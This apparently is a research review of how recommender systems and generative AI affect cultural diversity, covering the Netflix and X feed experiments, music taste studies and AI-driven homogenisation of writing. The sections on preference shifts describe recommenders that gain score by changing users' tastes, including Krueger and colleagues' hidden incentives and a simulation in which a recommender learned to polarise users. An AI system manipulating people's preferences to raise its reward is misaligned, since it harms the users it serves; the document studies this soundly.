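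The 2026 simulations added listening records from the music site Last.fm and tracked each run monthly. At the end of two simulated years, individuals again generally spread their consumption more evenly when they relied more on recommendations. Total purchases on Amazon became more concentrated as reliance increased, while the concentration of total listening on Last.fm changed much less. But within each run, individual consumption became less even over time. Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that the apparent gain in individual diversity is "illusory" and that the feedback loop gradually narrows what people consume.

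Their own results give reason to doubt that the recommender causes this decline. The decline was similar at every level of reliance on recommendations they tested, including zero, so something else in the simulation is probably responsible. One candidate is the rule that 40 per cent of the items customers consider when choosing for themselves come from their own past favourites.

The measure is also a poor guide to range, because it covers only the items a person has consumed. Someone who plays only one song would score 0, the same as someone who plays a thousand songs equally often. Barlacchi and colleagues acknowledge this problem in one of their Last.fm results, where listeners' scores improved because they spread their plays more evenly over music they already listened to.

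### Why the results conflict

Much of the disagreement disappears once one asks what each study compared.

| Evidence | Compared with | Individual consumption | Total consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotify podcasts, in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* | Recommendations without personalisation | Less varied | More varied |
| Wayfair, in *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* | Popular items | No result given here | More varied |
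| Netflix test, Aridor and colleagues | The same recommender, up to 60 days older | More titles | Slightly less concentrated |
| 2025 simulation, Barlacchi and colleagues | No reliance on recommendations | More even | More concentrated for most algorithms |
| 2026 simulations, Barlacchi and colleagues | Earlier months of the same run | Less even | More concentrated |

Personalisation will usually compare well with a list of hits, which sends everyone to the same few titles. It may compare less well with letting people find things for themselves. The simulations are meant to make that second comparison, but they rely on assumptions about how people would choose unaided, and the 2025 version leaves out price, brand loyalty and the wish for something new. No experiment described here took recommendations away from a large group of people for several years.

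The measured change in concentration also depends on the index used. Zielnicki and colleagues estimate that showing everyone the most popular titles would raise the Herfindahl-Hirschman index by 42.5 per cent but lower the Gini coefficient by only 0.1 per cent. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index squares each title's share, so it responds mainly to the hits. The Gini coefficient reflects differences across the whole catalogue, where most titles have a tiny share under any system. The Netflix test used the Herfindahl-Hirschman index and the simulations used the Gini coefficient, so their percentages are not comparable.

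The evidence doesn't show that recommenders generally narrow what people consume. On a large platform with good data, better personalisation seems to move some attention from the biggest hits to moderately popular works. It is still reasonable to worry that attention will become more concentrated on smaller platforms, with cruder algorithms, or over several years.

### More variety with more reliance

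The Netflix test that found more varied viewing also found that subscribers relied more on recommendations. Aridor and colleagues recorded whether the first title played in each session came from a recommendation, a search or a list of saved titles, or was one the subscriber had already started. The share that came from recommendations rose by 0.5 per cent in relative terms, so a share of 60 per cent would become 60.3 per cent. Subscribers also played slightly more per visit.

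In their model, the two changes have the same cause. When the software correctly predicts that a subscriber would prefer a lesser-known film to the hit, it recommends that film, and she has more reason to accept the recommendation. Viewing becomes less concentrated because people follow the recommendations. The effects are small, but they come from only two months of routine work. Aridor and colleagues estimate that this work increased the number of days on which people watched something by about one-twentieth as much as ten years of improvements at Netflix had.

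Subscribers may accept more suggestions because the suggestions have improved, so greater reliance on them is not necessarily a loss. The test recorded how people found their films but could not show whether they could have found them on their own.

A diversity index doesn't measure how much people choose for themselves. One listener may play the same six albums every week because she compared them with many others and decided they were the best. She would score far below a listener whose app played him forty new artists in a month, even if he had looked for none of them.

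## Whether recommenders change what people want

The Netflix test and the shopping simulations tracked what people consumed, which can change while their tastes stay the same. A woman may play more dance music this month only because her app queues more of it. To find out whether she now likes it more, someone would have to stop the app from queuing it and see whether she looks for it herself. If she does, what the app played has changed what she wants, which is called a preference shift.

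The third claim in the chain, that people's likes move towards the recommender's criterion, requires shifts of this kind. Theorists can explain why a recommender might gain from these shifts, and have reproduced them in simulations. Experiments with real users have mostly measured political attitudes, and very few have measured taste.

### Why a change of taste can pay

Suppose a music app plays a listener a batch of songs in each of two months and is scored on the share she finishes. She likes folk and finishes half the folk songs she hears. At first she finishes only 40 per cent of dance tracks, but a month of them would change her taste, and she would finish 80 per cent in the second month.

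| | First month | Second month | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serve her present taste (folk) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Shift her taste (dance) | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

A one-step optimiser plays folk because it scores best in the current month, while a two-step optimiser plays dance because it has the higher total over both months. The software can learn to change her taste without being instructed to, as long as its records show that people who heard dance tracks one month finished more songs the next.

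The shift can earn more even if future points are heavily discounted. If a point next month is worth γ points now, the shift earns more when 0.4 + 0.8γ is greater than 0.5 + 0.5γ, which is true when γ is above one third. Over ten months, folk would earn 5.0 points and dance 7.6, provided the new taste lasted.

Some tastes may be easier to satisfy than others. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) suggest that this could be because a platform has more content for some tastes, or because people who strongly like one kind of content engage more than people with mild preferences. They add that recommenders have traditionally optimised one step at a time, but that interest in training them for long-term engagement has grown quickly, with notable work at YouTube and Meta. The usual method is reinforcement learning,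 in which software learns by trial and error to maximise its total reward over a series of decisions.

The example doesn't settle whether the listener loses anything. She finishes more songs than before and may be delighted to have discovered dance music, but the score would be the same if it had merely become easier to keep her listening.

### How training can bring the incentive out

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) describe a more general version of the problem in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift occurs when an algorithm's behaviour changes the data it receives. A recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can raise its score by making better predictions or by changing its users so that they are easier to predict.

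A service's users may change as a group because individuals acquire new interests or because the mix of people using the service changes. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a news outlet whose inflammatory stories attract readers with extreme views and drive moderate readers away. The outlet's average reader becomes more extreme even if nobody has changed their mind. So a platform-wide change in what people click on is weak evidence that anyone's taste has changed.

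According to Krueger and colleagues, an algorithm can change its own data without doing harm. A good collision alarm in a car does this, because drivers who hear it avoid the crash it predicted. The problem arises when an algorithm raises its score in a way its designers did not intend.

Krueger and colleagues say an incentive is present whenever some behaviour would raise the algorithm's score. This doesn't imply that the algorithm has wishes or plans. They call the incentive hidden if training would not lead the algorithm to that behaviour, and revealed if it would. The one-step music app has an incentive to change the listener's taste, but the incentive is hidden because the app's training doesn't take next month into account. They found that changing the training method can reveal an incentive even when the score stays the same.

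Krueger and colleagues tested this with a simple game in which an algorithm repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate. Cooperating lowers its reward by half a point now and raises it by a full point in the next round. An algorithm that maximises only its current reward should never cooperate, and the basic versions almost never learned to. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many copies in parallel and periodically overwrites the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best. Copies that happened to cooperate built up higher rewards, so the procedure tended to keep and multiply them. With large populations, the algorithms often ended up cooperating.

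In a simulated news service, population-based training made the recommender more accurate, but it also made readers' interests drift faster and further. The extra drift appeared only among recommenders that were more than 60 per cent accurate. Krueger and colleagues had built some drift into the simulation by making every article at the top of the page increase the reader's interest in its topic. The experiment therefore shows that a training method can increase drift, but not that real readers drift in this way.

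The result also makes a recommender that optimises only the next click less reassuring. If a platform tests rival versions of its ranker for two months, a version that has made its users easier to satisfy could win, even though no version was trained to look beyond the next click. This is an inference from the simulation, and outsiders would find it hard to check.

### Predicting a shift from the logs

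Carroll and colleagues propose a four-step method for estimating, before a platform releases a new recommender, how it would change people's tastes.

1. Collect records of the lists each user saw and the item the user chose from each list.
2. Train a neural network to infer the user's changing taste from those records.
3. Simulate the new recommender. It produces a list, the network predicts what the user would choose, and the simulation adds that choice to the user's history before producing the next list.
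4. Compare the resulting tastes with "safe shifts", meaning changes that the designers are willing to trust, and mark the recommender down for departing from them.

For the second step, Carroll and colleagues assume a rule that connects choices with taste. If a list contains equally common items, the chance that a user picks item x is proportional to

exp(β × u·x)

Here u is a list of numbers describing her taste, x is a list describing the item, and u·x measures how well they match, as in X's search for candidate posts. The number β sets how consistently she picks the best match. Training adjusts the network's estimates of u so that the choices in the logs become likely.

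For the fourth step they use two benchmarks: the taste the user started with, and the taste she would develop if the recommender picked items at random. They call the second her natural preference shift and treat it as a rough stand-in for having no recommender. A penalised recommender maximises the sum of three scores, which measure how well its choices suit the taste the user acquires, her original taste and her natural taste.

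The penalty would change the result for the folk listener. Judged by her original taste, the dance tracks are worth 0.4 in both months. The sums below assume that random songs would not have changed her taste.

| | By the taste she acquires | By her original taste | By her natural taste | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folk | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Dance | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.8 |

Folk now has the higher sum. If random songs would have turned her towards dance just as quickly, dance's third figure would rise to 1.2 and its sum to 3.2, so the recommender could go ahead with dance.

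Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users. A recommender trained for long-term engagement scored 7.49 on engagement, 31 per cent more than the 5.71 of a one-step version. But judged by the users' original tastes, its choices scored −0.08, compared with 1.99 for the one-step version, which also changed users' tastes, though by less. With the penalty, the long-term recommender's choices scored 6.21 by the original tastes, but its engagement fell by 30 per cent to 5.28, which Carroll and colleagues describe as a slight loss.

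Those figures come from tests with full knowledge of how the simulated users' tastes changed. A real platform would have to rely on the network's estimates. In the simulation, these ranked the penalised and unpenalised recommenders correctly but made the unpenalised one look better than it was, with an estimated sum of 8.91 when the true sum was 6.33.

All this evidence comes from simulations. The simulated users followed a rule from an economic model in which people adopt tastes that suit what they expect to be offered. Carroll and colleagues deliberately chose a setting in which a long-term recommender would act on its incentive. They write that nobody had yet measured how often recommenders cause unwanted shifts in practice. Sparr's master's thesis, *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022), builds on a simulation by Evans and Kasirzadeh in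 which a simple recommender learned to polarise its users. Sparr does not claim that real recommenders are doing this, or even that they currently could.

### Which changes are wrong

Changing someone's taste is not wrong in itself. A child picks up tastes from her parents' records, and a good music teacher persuades a bored class to listen to a string quartet twice. Anyone who objects to recommenders because they change people's tastes therefore needs some way to tell a bad change from a good one.

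Random recommendations are a poor benchmark because people don't develop their taste by listening to random songs, and a listener who heard only those might never learn to enjoy music that takes patience. Carroll and colleagues accept that any list of safe shifts will be incomplete and that their method will penalise some harmless changes.

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, argue that how to address preference manipulation depends on users' meta-preferences, which are preferences about their own preferences. Someone may have a guilty pleasure, such as a film she enjoys but wishes she didn't. People may also wish for tastes they lack, as one of the researchers does: he dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, because he feels he is missing out.

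On this view, a recommender can wrong people by leaving their tastes unchanged. Suppose a man wants to learn to like opera. If an app plays him arias, he will skip more tracks for a while, but if the plan works, his taste will change with his full approval. A second app that keeps playing the rock he already likes will get fewer skips, but it won't help him change his taste as he wanted. A penalty based on his original taste would favour the second app.

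Ashton and Franklin add that people also care about how their tastes change. Most people welcome a change that comes from learning or experience they have sought out, but they are less likely to welcome the same change if a company caused it deliberately and without permission. Ashton and Franklin suggest that if a recommender can predict the effect of what it is about to show, it should ask the user's permission first. They compare this to film classification, which warns viewers about a film's content before they watch.

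The scores alone are not enough to decide whether the app should play dance music to the folk listener. That would also depend on whether she would like to become a dance fan and whether she minds the app making her one.

But meta-preferences can shift too. Ashton and Franklin think they are more stable than ordinary preferences, but say that an experience such as chronic illness can change them. They concede that a recommender could first change a user's meta-preferences and then change her tastes with her apparent approval, but leave open how easy that would be.

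The timing of the question also matters. If the app asks the folk listener before her taste changes, she has to judge a taste she has never had. If it asks afterwards, she is likely to say she is glad because she now loves dance music, but a listener whose standards had dropped might say the same. Her approval would be more convincing if she gave it both before and after the change, but most tastes change too slowly for anyone to think of asking.

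I still think Ashton and Franklin's test is better than a comparison with random songs, because it distinguishes the opera listener from someone developing a habit he dislikes.

### What switching feeds did to political attitudes

The best field evidence that a recommender can change people's minds comes from politics. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, reports an experiment with active X users in the United States. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned participants to either the ranked For You feed or the chronological one and paid them to use it for about seven weeks. X was not involved, and 4,965 people completed the experiment.

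Before the experiment, 76 per cent of the participants used the ranked feed and the rest used the chronological one. Random assignment therefore let the researchers compare chronological-feed users who switched the algorithm on with those who left it off, and ranked-feed users who switched it off with those who left it on.

Switching the algorithm on moved an index of opinions about policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. If opinions follow a bell curve, that would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. Among those who switched, 25.2 per cent considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6 per cent of those who did not. Switching the algorithm off moved the index by only 0.02 standard deviations, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The test of switching off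 had about three times as many participants as the test of switching on, so a small sample doesn't explain the null result.

Neither switch changed which party people identified with or their affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that such loyalties are too rigid to change in a few weeks. The opinions that did change were mostly those of Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to compare groups reliably.

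The researchers also collected the first 100 posts in both feeds from several hundred participants. Conservative posts made up 14.6 per cent of the chronological feed and 17.1 per cent of the ranked one. Posts from news organisations made up 26.7 and 11.3 per cent respectively, and those from political activists 21.5 and 27.3 per cent.

The experiment shows that a recommender can change attitudes, but it does not test whether X gained by making users easier to satisfy. The changes may have been a by-product of showing people whatever drew engagement. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, takes this view in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026). He thinks the same kind of ranking could favour other political views in other countries.

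### Why switching off may reveal nothing

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference between switching the algorithm on and switching it off to the accounts people followed. After seven weeks, 11.7 per cent of those who had switched it on followed a conservative account, compared with 8.0 per cent of those who had stayed on the chronological feed. People who switched the algorithm off kept following the accounts they already had, so their chronological feeds still showed posts from accounts the algorithm had introduced.

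A smaller analysis supports this. The researchers examined participants' chronological feeds at the end of the study, whichever feed they had been using. The chronological feeds of people who had switched the algorithm on held 60 per cent more posts by conservative accounts than those of people who had not.

This affects whether people can take back what they have delegated. A user who turns the algorithm off regains control over the order of the posts she sees, but the accounts she follows still reflect the algorithm's earlier choices. Similarly, a listener who turned off a music app's recommendations could still have the playlists and favourite artists he had acquired through them.

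The explanation is plausible but incomplete, since people may keep an opinion once they have formed it, whatever their feed contains. No participant went through both switches, so the evidence for persistence comes from comparing two different groups. The people who began on the chronological feed had chosen it over the default, which may have made them react differently. Gauthier and colleagues found that age, education and other recorded characteristics did not account for the difference, but could not rule out personality.

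Their explanation helps make sense of an earlier result. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta to study its platforms Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. They moved consenting users from the default ranked feeds to chronological ones for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. Yet their political knowledge, polarisation and other key attitudes did not change significantly.

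The Meta study doesn't rule out a political effect from feed algorithms, because it only tested switching the algorithm off. Switching it off had no detectable effect on attitudes on X either. If an algorithm mainly affects people's attitudes when they first use it, a study of long-standing users will miss that effect. The two results are therefore compatible, but showing that Facebook's algorithm had an earlier effect would take a test of switching it on.

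Experiments modelled on YouTube need a different explanation, because they did increase people's exposure to slanted recommendations. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with 8,883 people on a site built to resemble YouTube. In three of them, participants watched a first video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose further videos, up to five in all, from four recommendations at a time. Three of the four recommendations took the same side as the video just watched in the slanted version, compared with two in the balanced version. The fourth experiment assigned people to sequences of videos that either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme.

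The slanted recommendations changed what people watched but had hardly any effect on their opinions. The videos could persuade, since the choice of first video did affect moderates. But a session lasted only 15 to 30 minutes, and participants could not build up a list of channels that would keep supplying similar videos. Liu and colleagues say they cannot rule out effects from long exposure or on small groups of vulnerable people, but their results count against the popular idea that an evening of recommendations turns ordinary viewers into extremists.

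Feelings about political parties can also change. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) ran a ten-day experiment with 1,256 X users during the 2024 presidential campaign. They used a language model to find posts expressing hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes, and moved those posts up or down in the feed. This altered affective polarisation, which X's ordinary algorithm did not do in seven weeks, so targeting one kind of post can apparently have an effect that the ordinary algorithm did not have over a longer period.

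### Evidence about taste

A post can change someone's opinion about a war or a criminal investigation by making a claim, true or false, but songs rarely change musical taste that way. People often come to like a style by hearing it repeatedly. In *Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners*, Porcaro, Gómez and Castillo (2022) report that researchers now commonly accept that familiarity plays a large part in musical preference, although individual studies conflict. Recommenders determine much of what becomes familiar, so they could change taste this way, but this doesn't establish whether they do so on a large scale.

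Porcaro and colleagues' own study is among the few direct tests. They recruited 110 people aged 18 to 42 in Italy, Spain and Portugal who knew little about electronic music and didn't much like it. For the first four weeks, the researchers only gathered information. For the next four, participants listened to a mix of electronic music every weekday, with one group getting more diverse mixes than the other. The researchers questioned everyone again four weeks after the listening ended.

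One study found that recommendations, especially diverse ones, could make listeners more open to electronic music and more curious about it. Listeners also held less firmly to their earlier associations with the genre, both good and bad. This suggests that the choice of recommender affects whether people's tastes broaden or narrow.

The study is small and lacks a comparison group that heard no electronic music. Participants were also paid to listen, whereas users of an ordinary app can skip whatever they dislike. Porcaro and colleagues set out to measure attitudes rather than behaviour, and a person can become more open to a genre without ever choosing to play it.

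Other work suggests that tastes don't change easily. *Let Me Introduce You* notes that it is hard to interest people in songs outside their usual preferences, even when a recommender has found one they would value. The study tested introductions to such songs and found that they worked partly by absorbing listeners in a story and partly by making them think. Liang and Willemsen, in *Exploring the longitudinal effects of nudging on users' music genre exploration behavior*, point out that new tastes often take time to develop, but earlier experiments had encouraged people to explore new music only within a single session.

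Evidence on films and books is even thinner. Porcaro and colleagues cite work by Adomavicius and others in which recommendations influenced consumers' ratings, but a person can rate a film more highly without wanting to see another like it. No long field experiment seems to have measured whether recommendations change what people want to watch or read. Such an experiment would have to give new subscribers different recommenders for a year or more, then compare what each group chose from the same catalogue without recommendations.

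## How generative AI enters creative work, and why its output grows alike

Generative AI adds new works to a culture, so it could change that culture even if recommenders didn't change anyone's taste. The main worry is that collective diversity will fall, this time in what people make. Researchers call this homogenisation. Using AI may improve an author's story while also making it more like everyone else's.

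### The stages of creative work

Creative work usually starts from a brief, such as a request for a jazz festival poster. Someone then comes up with ideas, turns one into a draft, picks the best version and revises it. People often repeat some of these stages, and they can hand any of them to AI. The table gives an example of each.

| Stage | Writing | Design | Music |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | Turn an editor's email into a list of requirements | Turn a client's wishes into instructions for an image | Describe the mood that a film scene needs |
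| Ideas | Suggest ten plots | Suggest subjects and layouts | Suggest a theme or a chord sequence |
| Draft | Write the whole story | Produce the picture | Produce a complete track with a sung vocal |
| Selection | Say which opening is strongest | Rank six versions | Pick the best take |
| Revision | Shorten, restructure, correct | Change the colours, extend the background | Mix and master |

*Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (Jo and Raghavan, 2026) records what 100 people asked a chatbot to do while they wrote a short story. Of the 357 requests, 38 per cent were for edits, 30 per cent for full stories, 14 per cent for advice or other help with the story and 3 per cent for spelling and grammar. Of the writers, 91 per cent asked for at least one complete draft. The figures may understate the demand for ideas, because the writers had spent up to five minutes planning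 without AI beforehand.

*What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) suggests a similar division of labour for design. A game designer could write the plan, then work with AI coding agents to build and refine the game.

Musicians' use of AI is harder to observe. The Decoder's *The flood of AI music* cites a Rolling Stone investigation which found that leading producers and songwriters use generators but keep quiet about it for fear of a backlash. Listeners' acceptance of AI seems to depend on the stage at which it is used. In a poll of 9,000 people in eight countries for the streaming service Deezer, 45 per cent would accept their favourite artist using AI to produce, mix or master a track, but 54 per cent would find it unacceptable for the artist to use it to create a full track with little human involvement (Wendel 2026, *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*).

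### How much AI music reaches listeners

Deezer has screened uploads for fully AI-generated music since January 2025. The table below combines figures from Engadget's *Deezer reports 18 percent of the music uploaded to its service* (2025), The Decoder and Paste's *Over half of new Deezer uploads are AI-generated*. The last column is a rough calculation from the two before it.

| | AI tracks a day | Share of uploads | Other tracks a day |
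|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | About 10,000 | 10% | About 90,000 |
| Later in 2025 | 20,000 | Over 18% | About 90,000 |
| April 2026 | Nearly 75,000 | 44% | About 95,000 |
| June 2026 (announced in July) | 90,000 | Over 50% | Under 90,000 |

The number of other tracks has barely changed, which suggests that AI music has added to what people were already releasing. But Deezer's tool looks for fully generated tracks from popular generators such as Suno and Udio. A song that someone wrote with AI help would count as one of the other tracks, so the table gives little evidence of how people now make their own music.

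Few people seem to play the generated tracks. In April 2026 they drew 1 to 3 per cent of streams on Deezer, and the company attributed 85 per cent of those to bots and other fraud, so genuine plays of AI tracks made up 0.15 to 0.45 per cent of all streams. However, Deezer does not recommend the tracks it detects as AI-generated, which lowers their share. People might hear far more of them on a service that recommended them.

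Listeners may also hear AI music without realising it. The Decoder reports that in a blind test for Deezer, 97 per cent of participants couldn't tell AI-generated tracks from human-made ones. Listeners who can't tell the difference can't avoid AI music unless somebody labels it.

Wendel reports that nearly 57 per cent of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer in October 2026 already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. In the survey, 74 per cent of streaming users thought they had none. These figures come from different groups, since the Deezer users had just changed service and the survey sampled streaming users in general. If the two groups were alike, at least 31 per cent of users would be wrong about their own playlists, because only 43 per cent could have no such track. The 57 per cent includes people with a single AI track among thousands of songs.

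Text and images are harder to count, because people publish them across the web and no single service screens every upload. For text, researchers can at least study what people ask chatbots for. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 26,070 requests that had many possible good answers. Of these, 58 per cent were for creative content and 15 per cent were for ideas. The requests come from a filtered set of conversations with GPT-4, a model from 2023, and they don't show how much of the resulting text anyone published.

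Evidence about creative jobs is weaker still. Wendel reports that 69 per cent of people think fully AI-generated music threatens musicians' livelihoods, but that figure measures opinion. Only records of employment and pay could show how many have lost work. The steady flow of other uploads doesn't settle the question either, since a musician can keep releasing songs while earning less from them.

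Fraud is one way musicians lose money. Streaming services pay royalties from a shared pool, so payments for plays by bots reduce everyone else's share. The Decoder reports that a North Carolina man pleaded guilty to collecting more than eight million dollars this way, using hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs.

### Why different people get similar work

Companies train their models on much of the same material. Jiang and colleagues suggest that this overlap, or training one model on another's output, could help explain why rival models give similar answers. They add that the causes remain unclear because companies don't publish the details of their training.

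Tuning probably narrows the range further. After a model has learned to continue text, developers usually adjust it to produce answers that people rate highly. Suppose 60 per cent of readers like a story to open with dialogue and 40 per cent prefer a description. If a model opens with dialogue 60 per cent of the time and with a description otherwise, the chance that a reader gets the opening she prefers is

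(0.6 × 0.6) + (0.4 × 0.4) = 0.52

If 60 per cent of readers prefer an opening with dialogue, training for average approval favours a model that always opens that way, although the other 40 per cent never get what they prefer. Developers usually limit how much tuning can change a model, so real models keep some variety.

Dhingra's (2026) survey of research on variety in model output, *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, describes the same difficulty. Methods that average over people with different preferences produce models that fail to distinguish between users, which resembles popularity bias in a recommender. Dhingra also points out that uniform answers can be desirable when people ask for a fact, such as the capital of France, but not when they ask for a story.

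Many people also receive suggestions from the same model. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (Inoshita, Omura and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Anderson and colleagues in which people who used ChatGPT each came up with more ideas, but the group's ideas became more alike. The model had proposed similar ideas to different users. Each user could reasonably have felt more inventive, because nobody saw the others' suggestions.

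### Measuring how alike texts are

Researchers often measure collective diversity by the average distance between texts. Software turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, much as X's search does with posts. It then calculates a similarity s for each pair of texts, which is 1 if their lists match in direction and near 0 if the texts have little in common. The distance between two texts is 1 − s, and diversity is the average distance:

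D = (sum of 1 − s over all pairs) ÷ (number of pairs)

Suppose three stories have pairwise similarities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4. The distances are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.6, so D = 0.4. If everyone submitted the same story, D would be 0.

The result depends on the software that produces the embeddings, so a diversity of 0.4 in one study may not mean the same as 0.4 in another. The measure also mixes content with style. Li and colleagues note that a paraphrase can raise measured diversity without changing the plot.

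### The first experiments

Many later studies start from Doshi and Hauser's 2024 experiment on short stories. As Li and colleagues summarise it, ideas from AI led evaluators to rate individual stories as more creative, but made different writers' stories more similar. A writer who wants a better story therefore has a reason to use AI, even if everyone would prefer a more varied collection.

Moon and colleagues (2025) studied 2,200 college admissions essays. According to Inoshita and colleagues, each additional human essay contributed more new ideas than each additional GPT-4 essay, and changing the prompts and settings did not remove the gap. GPT-4 wrote its essays alone, so this comparison cannot show what happens when people choose and edit the text.

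Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, did study people working with AI, and also tested the role of tuning. They hired 38 experienced writers to produce 300 short argumentative essays on ten topics, such as the most important things students learn at school. Each session included one essay without AI, one with GPT-3 and one with InstructGPT. GPT-3 had learned only to continue text, while InstructGPT had also been tuned on human feedback. When a writer pressed the tab key, the software offered five continuations, which the writer could accept, edit or reject.

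Writers used both models about equally. They accepted roughly 70 per cent of the suggestions, and AI contributed about a third of the final text. But only InstructGPT made the essays significantly more alike. Padmakumar and He measured this by reducing each essay to its main points and scoring the overlap between essays from 0 to 1.

| | Without AI | GPT-3 | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap of main points | 0.154 | 0.158 | 0.166 |
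| Share of main points that were distinct | 79% | 78% | 74% |

The overlap was about 8 per cent higher with InstructGPT than without AI. The figures in the second row depend on how similar two points must be to count as the same, but InstructGPT had the lowest share at every threshold tested.

The increase in similarity came mainly from the passages InstructGPT had contributed. The text that people wrote themselves was no more alike than before, which suggests that they were not yet imitating the model. Since people relied on the untuned model just as much, the experiment is good evidence that tuning can cause homogenisation. However, the models only offered continuations, and both are now very old.

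### A hivemind, or answers to the same question?

Jiang and colleagues compared the output of more than 70 models and reported detailed results for 25. They asked each model for 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended requests. In 79 per cent of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to the same request exceeded 0.8. Average similarity between the answers of two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Two models in the Qwen family produced the same motto, word for word, for a social media page about success and wealth.

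The researchers call this pattern an "Artificial Hivemind". If they are right, a writer who switches from one company's model to another's may gain less variety than she expects. In their best-known example, they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time. On a two-dimensional map of the answers, most clustered around the idea that time is a river, and a smaller group clustered around the idea that time is a weaver.

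Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, accept that the answers are concentrated but think the evidence is not enough to support the conclusion. They put almost the same request about time to 15 newer models. Rivers appeared in 80.5 per cent of the answers and weavers in 13.6 per cent, and the models also compared time to pickpockets, sculptors, glaciers and other things. In answers from 43 of the original models, rivers reached 90.2 per cent and weaving only 3.3 per cent. The answers therefore had one dominant idea and many rare ones, rather than two clusters. Time was also among the topics with the least varied answers, out of the twelve they tried.

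Their more important objection is that two answers to the same request share a topic and usually a format, so comparing them with answers to unrelated requests, which have a similarity of about 0.11, makes 0.8 look more remarkable than it is. Schaeffer and colleagues instead looked at pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was about 0.7, and between 20 and 32 per cent of them exceeded 0.8, depending on how the researchers sorted the ideas. In the original study, 61 per cent of pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. Much of the measured similarity therefore comes from answering the same question, but some convergence remains.

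Part of the dispute is about wording. One version of the Hivemind paper presents the unrelated answers only as a reference for the scale and calls changes to training one part of a broader solution. Schaeffer and colleagues quote a stronger version, which says more general solutions are needed in training.

Neither team established how much people's answers would vary. Writers have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so the models may be reflecting a human habit. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online, but suspected that AI had written most of the responses and did not use them as a baseline. The experiments described below include people writing without AI, and most found that the unassisted work was more varied.

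### What better instructions can do

If a model can produce unusual answers but rarely does, a different request might bring them out. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of their request across 15 models and 12 topics, including one that told the model to write as a poet known for startling imagery. All five generally raised measured diversity. Among the answers the researchers could classify, the most effective rewordings cut the most common idea's share from 48 per cent to about 35 per cent.

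But the number of distinct ideas did not rise by a statistically significant amount, and the share of answers that could not be classified roughly doubled, from 20 per cent to between 39 and 45 per cent. Some of the added variety may therefore be in the wording. Schaeffer and colleagues did not test whether the new metaphors were good.

Inoshita and colleagues tested the effect of instructions on longer texts. For each of 1,375 student essays, they had GPT-5 mini write a new essay on the same topic and rewrite the original under three different instructions. These ranged from a general request for improvement to a specific one for stronger arguments and rebuttals. With the originals, this gave 6,875 essays. Another model then scored each essay's structure.

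The rewritten essays were far more uniform in how their parts connected, with variance, a measure of how widely scores spread, falling by 70 to 78 per cent. But they varied more in how many perspectives they considered. More specific instructions also made the depth of argument vary more between essays. So whether AI makes essays more alike depends partly on which feature is measured and what the model is asked to do. Since no students took part in the rewriting, the study cannot show what they would have accepted or changed.

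### Writers with a reason to be original

Participants in a short experiment may accept a bland suggestion because they want to finish and collect their pay. A novelist competing for readers has more reason to reject it. In two randomised trials, Jo and Raghavan tested whether such a reason makes a difference. In the first, 200 people wrote a story of 250 to 350 words, and in the second, 400 people wrote a pitch of 100 to 125 words for a digital camera.

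Half the participants in each trial had to try GPT-5 mini at least once and could otherwise use it as they wished. In both the AI group and the unaided group, half the people competed for originality bonuses. The other half could earn a bonus for technical quality, which any number of people could receive.

The AI's first full drafts were strikingly similar, and several stories began with "I woke up in...". Averaged across seven embedding measures, these drafts were 43 per cent more similar to one another than the final versions, which people had edited or asked the AI to change. The final texts written with AI were still significantly more alike than those written without it in 19 of 28 comparisons.

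The reward for originality helped as well. Among people with AI, it made the camera pitches significantly more varied on six of the seven embedding measures. Most of the differences for the stories were in the same direction but not statistically significant. The reward did not make AI-assisted writing as diverse as unaided work in either trial, and texts written for originality scored somewhat lower on technical quality.

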